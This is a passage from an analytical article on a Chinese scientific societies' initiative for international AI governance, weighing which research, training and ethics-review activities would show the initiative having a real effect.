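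The same caution applies to joint research and training. Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who directs an AI centre at Jomo Kenyatta University in Kenya, told CGTN that his university and Fudan already belonged to a UN-supported network for AI capacity building, and that this could speed things up. If that network ran a course for Kenyan engineers, it would be what the societies asked for, but it would be more the result of the network's work than of their initiative.

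The signatories' own activities are a better place to look for an effect, though routine work can easily be mistaken for a response. CCF and the other large societies hold conferences and run courses every year, and CAST already expects its members to help draft technical standards. A workshop on AI safety in the autumn of 2026 would therefore count as a result only if the organisers linked it to the initiative or did something new. A detailed guideline for ethics review, which the measures of March 2026 already allow societies to write, would be a stronger sign of an effect because it needs no agreement between governments. A joint research project with a computing society in Africa or Latin America would more directly test the initiative's promise of equal participation.

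The Beijing Science Declaration of October 2026 was closer than the April text to the global academic consensus the societies wanted, but it came from the International Science Council's meeting, not from the societies. Agreement among scientists that AI should be responsible also does not settle the harder question of who may check a laboratory's work.

Yao thinks scientists can help when governments are not ready to agree, because experts from different countries can discuss sensitive risks unofficially and bring back proposals that officials would find difficult to make first. The 2024 dialogue in Beijing did this with its red lines. The sixteen organisations could hold similar meetings with foreign societies without waiting for WAICO or the UN, if CAST allowed them to discuss points on which the Chinese government had not yet taken a position.
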